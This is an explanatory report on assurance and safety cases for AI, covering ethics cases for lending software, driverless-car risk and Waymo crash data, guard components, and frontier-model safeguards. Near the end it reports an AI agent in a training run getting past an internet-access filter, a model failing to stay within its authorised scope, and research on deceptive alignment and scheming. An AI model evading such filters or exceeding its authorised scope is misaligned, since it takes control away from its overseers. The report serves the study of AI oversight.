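| Method | What the team tries to show | Who must be convinced |
|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | Nobody affected could reasonably reject the system's use | Regulators, and the people affected or their trusted representatives |
| Menon and Alexander | The car follows a stated ethical position that fits local norms | Mainly regulators, though the public must be able to see the trade-offs |
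| Burr and Leslie | The project has met an ethical goal, such as fairness | Whoever receives the case, from an auditor to a member of the public |
| The BIG argument | The system is safe, and any trade-offs with other values are justified | Those who sign off safety cases, though the paper also addresses developers, lawyers and users |

### What the lender would still owe Ruth

If the lender wrote an excellent ethics assurance case for its software and published all of it, Ruth could learn how the software works and how the lender tested it for bias. She still couldn't learn why the lender refused her, because an assurance case is about the system as a whole and her complaint is about a single decision.

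The lender could add a claim that every refused applicant receives an explanation she can check, and support it with a sample of its letters. But only Ruth's own letter would make the lender accountable to her. An ethics assurance case can therefore provide some transparency directly, but it mostly contributes to accountability by providing evidence that the lender takes other steps, such as sending these letters.

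Even the transparency may be limited, because publishing everything could expose other people's finances in the training data and let competitors copy the lender's model. Burr and Leslie suggest that independent auditors examine sensitive evidence, and that developers write versions of the case with different levels of detail, including one in plain language. This is sensible, but Ruth would then be relying on the auditors' word, which would give her good grounds for confidence only if she had reason to think them competent and independent.

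### Disagreement, and losses that don't cancel out

An ethics assurance case also can't settle disagreements about what is right. Under PRAISE, a team must check that its system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The lender's software could fail this test even though it gives equally creditworthy people the same chance of a loan. If decades of refusals have left Ruth's group poorer, fewer of its members will qualify, and accurate scoring may help keep them poor. Some people would say the lender has done nothing wrong, while others would say it should change its terms to help the group. The lender can explain in its assurance case which view it took, but a critic who holds the other view could accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

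Porter and colleagues propose that specialists and affected people resolve such disputes through discussion, going back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjusting the plan until nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to endorse it. They might never reach that point in a bitter dispute, or they might reach it only because the weaker side gave up. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful groups could dominate, so they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept. The ethicist may be a weak safeguard, though, if the company picks and pays them.

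Weighing one group's loss against another's gain is also difficult. Suppose the driverless taxis save 10,000 passengers a little money each and put 50 taxi drivers out of work. A simple sum of the benefits might favour the taxis, but under PRAISE the passengers' savings can't outweigh the drivers' losses, because no group may bear risk without receiving some benefit or compensation. If the developers can't arrange a benefit or compensation for the drivers, they shouldn't deploy the taxis.

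That rule protects the drivers from being ignored, but it doesn't determine how much compensation is enough. If retraining helps 30 of the 50 drivers find new work, the passengers may consider the arrangement generous, while the other 20 drivers may reasonably disagree. Porter and colleagues say that researchers still don't know how much of each kind of risk is tolerable, or how to measure many of the quantities involved, including psychological harm, loss of privacy and non-financial benefits.

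The result also depends on which people the team considers. Porter and colleagues ask whether these should include the people who mine the metals for the taxis, or future generations who will live with the environmental effects. Leaving a group out makes the case easier to write and can make a harmful project look acceptable.

### Cases written for publicity

A company could use an ethics assurance case to improve its reputation without improving its product. Burr and Leslie consider this danger, often called "ethics washing", and reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise than a vague promise. A company that has to connect its claims to documented actions throughout a project will also find it harder to invent a justification at the end.

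The reply works only if critics can see the evidence and someone can make the company respond. A lender could publish an impressive diagram of its argument, keep the supporting documents secret, and gain much of the trust that a sound case would deserve. It could also publish so many documents that nobody could read them. The experiment with the biased bar exam model suggests that a long, detailed case may reassure people even when it is bad.

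Regulators could make this harder by requiring companies to publish the strongest objections they received, along with their answers. Journalists and applicants' groups could then judge the case by how well it deals with those objections.

### Trials so far

Much of the evidence for these methods consists of invented examples, such as the driverless taxi service and the hospital sorting tool. Menon and Alexander left a working case study for later. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) goes further, using PRAISE to build an ethics assurance case for AI voice agents in healthcare.

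Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, propose a related method and apply it to AI software that shortlists job applicants. They start from the ethical concerns of the software's users, collect evidence about those concerns, and have ethics experts or regulators check it. They say the case study shows that the method is effective, but an independent trial would be more convincing because they were testing their own method.

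The BIG paper reports a measured improvement in an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original system recommended a sudden large change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 35 per cent of patient cases. Clinicians had made such changes in 3 per cent of the same cases. A method for assuring machine learning led the researchers to penalise large changes during training and give the system information about how the dose was changing. After retraining, the figure fell to 8 per cent. The assurance work clearly improved the system's behaviour, but the hazard was physical and the researchers compared recommendations, not patient outcomes. The result therefore provides little evidence about the ethical part of the argument.

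Porter and colleagues suggest some practical signs that PRAISE works: teams can complete it, it helps them notice ethical problems that other methods miss, and it leads to changes that make a system's effects more equitable. A single case study could provide evidence of the first and perhaps the third, but researchers would have to try other methods on the same system to find out what those methods miss.

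Burr and Leslie expect ethics assurance cases to be hard to evaluate for the same reasons as safety cases, one of which is that serious accidents are rare. This is too pessimistic for some ethical hazards. A large lender may refuse thousands of people a month, so researchers could measure bias in its software within weeks instead of waiting decades for a serious accident. To test whether ethics assurance cases reduce bias, they would still need to compare many development teams, some with such cases and some without, because all the decisions made by one lender's software reflect the work of only one team.

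## Using a system before its safety has been shown

A lender can measure its software's bias within weeks, but only by using the software to decide real applications. Much of the evidence about a new system comes from using it, so somebody has to decide whether to start before that evidence exists. Going ahead hurts people if the system turns out to be dangerous, but if it was safe all along, waiting hurts the people it would have helped. Both groups are easy to identify with driverless cars, because human drivers continue to kill people while regulators wait.

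### The price of waiting for better cars

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates road deaths under different policies. Its users choose how safe driverless cars are when they go on sale and how safe they become, how quickly people switch to them, and whether they lead people to travel more. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article about the results, compares two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined:

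| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than the average human driver | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, partly because the cars learn from driving, so wide use improves them sooner. But in the first scenario they become nearly perfect by 2035, only five years before the cautious regulators release theirs, so most of the difference in deaths probably comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier.

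The general result depends less on those dates. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the researchers' finding that releasing cars when they are 10 per cent better saves more lives than waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent better. This held in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, and in the short term under nearly all of them. Kalra draws a milder conclusion. She told RAND that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the report.

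The model is about cars that are imperfect, which is different from being unassured. Its users enter how safe the cars are, which a regulator can't do. Kalra, who had earlier co-written the report with the 275-million-mile calculation, acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a chosen level of safety.

A 10 per cent improvement is especially hard to detect. Suppose a self-driving car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers, who kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Researchers would need about 55 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is safer at all. Human drivers would kill about 600 people over that distance. That distance is less than 2 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, but no company could drive it before releasing the car.

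Regulators therefore have to act on a probability, and how high it needs to be depends on how many lives could be saved or lost. Suppose a fleet will drive 10 billion miles a year, on which human drivers would kill 109 people. If the cars are 10 per cent safer, they will save about 11 lives a year. If they are 50 per cent more dangerous, they will cause about 55 more deaths. If these are the only two possibilities, releasing the cars saves lives on average only if regulators are at least 83 per cent sure that the cars are safer. If the safer cars were 80 per cent safer instead of 10, 38 per cent would be enough. Counting what the cars learn, and the chance to withdraw them if they do badly, would lower both thresholds. Even so, the case for early release is weakest for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, which are the cars Kalra and Groves wanted to release.

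### Deaths saved and deaths moved

Menon and Alexander (2018) argue in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that if a new system moves risk from some people to others, somebody must explicitly justify the transfer, even when the total risk falls. They don't rule such transfers out. Compulsory vaccination, for example, reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

In their paper on driverless cars, Menon and Alexander apply this to Kalra and Groves. A total of lives saved doesn't show how the deaths are distributed among drivers, passengers and pedestrians, or whether the people who now face more risk have agreed to it. People who misjudge the risk can't give informed consent. Menon and Alexander suggest that the people most likely to think driverless cars are safe may also bear more of the danger, because they have less economic power. The cars could also harm people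 indirectly, by causing traffic jams that delay ambulances. The developers who decide how the cars drive would not be on the road when those decisions go wrong.

Delaying driverless cars also imposes risks on people who haven't consented. A cyclist killed by a drunk driver in 2030 did not consent to a policy that kept driverless cars off the road until 2040. Lack of consent therefore can't by itself be a reason to prefer human drivers. The complaint about distribution is harder to answer, and it suggests a usable test of whether driverless cars would put any group in more danger than it is in now.

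Some transfers of risk are between people living at different times. Menon and Alexander consider accepting a higher risk in the short term so that fewer people die in the long term. They say that developers would have to demonstrate the long-term reduction in deaths and justify the choice in the safety case, because in the meantime the risk may not be as low as reasonably practicable. Kalra and Groves's first scenario doesn't need this justification, since its cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. A company that releases a car without knowing whether it is safer does need it, because pedestrians may be harmed while the company learns how to protect future ones.

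In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Koopman and the lawyer Widen make a broader case against judging cars by total deaths. They agree that driverless cars should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they don't think this is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

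Koopman and Widen admit that such neat patterns are unlikely. The examples work because each pattern points to a fault that engineers could fix, and a good overall safety record doesn't excuse leaving it unfixed. American regulators already usually order recalls over a specific dangerous feature rather than a model's overall crash rate. Courts don't offset deaths against lives saved either. In their words, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". This is a good argument about who should answer for a crash, but a weaker one about whether to release the cars, because refusing the second fleet would mean ten times as many pedestrian deaths.

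A low overall crash rate can also hide crashes caused by a computer driver. Suppose a company fits all its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds a computer driver that causes some. The cars might still crash less often than the average car on the road, which is older and has no such brakes, even though they would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it switched on than off.

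Companies can't measure deaths accurately during a system's first years of use, so Koopman and Widen want them to follow the industry's agreed safety standards before releasing it, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Regulators would then have grounds for confidence without waiting for deaths to occur.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

When Koopman and Widen wrote, companies were each claiming one to three million driverless miles. They thought about a hundred times as many might be needed to learn much about deaths. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has now driven that far. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied a smaller set of Waymo's journeys. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the main result of that study, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir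 évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports further figures from both the IIHS study and Waymo's own analysis.

| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | Not compared here | 68% fewer than human drivers |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
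| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not compared here |

The agreement on injuries is impressive, since the IIHS has no obvious reason to favour Waymo. The 95 per cent figure is imprecise. Waymo says it represents 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the estimate for human drivers is right, a count that small is compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

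Despite the worry about shifted risk, the large groups of vulnerable road users so far seem to have benefited at least as much as everyone else. According to Clubic, Waymo found 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. Smart Cities Dive reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into cars with human drivers, although Koopman and Widen had warned that cautious computer drivers might provoke such crashes. The figures don't show whether a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, faces more danger than before.

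Waymo's results differ between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than human drivers, though the sample was small. This variation is a reason to be cautious about applying the average to a new city.

The comparison with human drivers is the most disputed part:

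- People don't report every minor crash, so Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to the human injury figures. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75 per cent.
- Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, that it almost never snows in these areas, and that Waymo can't adjust for everything, such as the time of day.
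- Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who say that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with the average American car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mostly shows that automatic braking works. This is the risk subsidy again, and the published totals can't exclude it.

Infobae also says that Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, a count that includes any physical contact. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a newspaper report from Arizona, says that in 43 per cent of Waymo's collisions the change in speed was below one mile an hour. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, add that the federal reports don't include the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

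The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Waymo's total is now very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumed no deaths, and the Arizona report describes at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. Waymo probably did not cause his death, but Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers counts all road deaths, regardless of fault. Waymo also drove those miles with many versions of its software.

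Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, long before anyone could have had this evidence. The early passengers and the people around them were exposed to an uncertain risk, and in this case they did well. Their experience doesn't show that companies should simply start driving, because Uber's test programme also exposed the public to an unproven car and killed a woman. The contrast suggests that a company can limit the possible harm by starting with a small fleet and expanding only as the evidence comes in. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If a small fleet were twice as dangerous, three million miles would probably be enough to show it, and the fleet would have caused about 11 extra injury crashes by then.

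Starting with a small deployment protects people less well against a fault that affects every car at once. Koopman and Widen give the example of a bad software update, which could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it. A fleet's good record is weak evidence that an update is safe, because the new version has no record yet.

### Guards for components that nobody can assure

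Driverless cars have frequent small accidents that people can count. In some other uses of AI, the first serious failure might be the harm that people need to prevent, so confidence would have to come from understanding the system. Bloomfield and Rushby think that gaining this understanding is the main obstacle. They argue that assuring a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of its behaviour, which engineers can have for conventional software but not for software learned from examples.

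They therefore propose to trust the AI as little as possible. Engineers let it do the difficult work, but simpler components that they can assure check its decisions and override dangerous ones. In an infusion pump, AI software might choose the dose while a short conventional program blocks any dose above a fixed limit. To be confident that the pump won't exceed that limit, the hospital then needs strong evidence only about the short program.

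If the AI makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in a million of these, a dangerous decision gets through once in a billion hours. This requires the guard to be that reliable on the decisions the AI actually gets wrong. Suppose a car's AI fails mostly in fog, where the guard's sensors also work badly and the guard misses one mistake in ten. A dangerous decision would then get through about once in 10,000 hours.

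Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that while a guard for a pump needs only a number, a guard for a car has to locate other road users, which usually requires machine learning too. They suggest reducing the trust placed in that machine learning by using several different systems, asking for explanations, and dividing the car's operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. These measures make a failure less likely, but they don't restore the near-complete understanding that assurance would require.

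The approach is harder still to apply to a general-purpose language model, because nobody can write down a limit, like the highest safe dose of a drug, for every harmful use of its answers. The guard on a language model is often another AI system that looks for dangerous requests, so somebody has to justify confidence in that system as well.

### "Cannot rule out" and "failed the test"

Developers of advanced AI have begun to add safeguards when they cannot show that a system is safe without them. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model needed them. But it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model might substantially help someone with basic technical training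 make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of dangerous uses.

OpenAI faced a similar question in August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of capability, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its precautions no longer depended on a lack of evidence that the model was below it.

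These decisions place the burden on the developer, roughly as British safety law places it on an employer who could have done more. They also reasonably treat the missing evidence as informative. When a weak model fails difficult tests, its failure is evidence that it can't do much harm. When a stronger model starts to pass them, the developer loses that evidence because the model has gained abilities that could make it more dangerous.

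The burden of the uncertainty falls mainly on the developer and on customers with innocent purposes, such as a biologist whose question the safeguards block by mistake. That seems fair if the possible harm is a mass killing whose victims would have had no say. But adding safeguards changes what needs assurance. If Anthropic can't show that a model is too weak to help with a weapon, it needs grounds for believing its safeguards will stop people from getting that help.

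GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case because OpenAI withheld it on evidence of a fault, not for lack of assurance. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company should therefore change the model before testing it again. If the model had merely lacked assurance, better tests might have shown that it was safe enough all along.

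### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to supply the missing assurance by writing safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan call these "alignment safety cases" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) and compare them with the ones engineers write for aircraft and reactors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them.

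Their main criticism is that these cases start too late. In a typical one, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because testers could not find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues reply that airliners are safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and that tests, such as firing a bird into an engine, confirm only part of that work. A safety case should therefore begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

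Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how researchers construct the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Another proposal defines harm as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask when a system that pursues the wrong goal would count as hazardous under this definition. Engineers would normally list the wrong goal as a hazard and then estimate how severe its effects could be.

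Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative with two dangerous events: a model helping someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. With weapons, for example, it might go through these steps:

1. Try to remove the hazard, by taking dangerous material out of the training data. The data are too vast for this to work completely.
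2. Reduce the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which also works imperfectly.
3. Add further protection against the requests that still get through.
4. Record the risk that remains, and name someone who is responsible for accepting it.

The last step would force some uncomfortable decisions. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, that reduced the rate of scheming in models from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That is real progress, but somebody would still have to justify accepting the remainder. Not every instance would do serious harm, but a rate of one in a hundred is far higher than one in a million.

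They are less convincing on the worst outcomes. They observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the usual formula might make the risk infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so the principle would require every precaution, including not building the model. Developers would need another way to decide how much catastrophic risk is tolerable.

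Researchers have concentrated on finished models partly because nobody understands how training decisions affect a frontier model nearly as well as engineers understand how design checks prevent faults in aircraft software. A complete record of those decisions would therefore support less confidence than a similar record for an airliner. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for AI. They assembled their example from published research as an illustration, and they haven't tested it on a real model against a release-only case.

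They are still right that a case written for release can come too late, because a model can do harm before its release. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether such confidence amounts to assurance unless OpenAI shows them the grounds for it.
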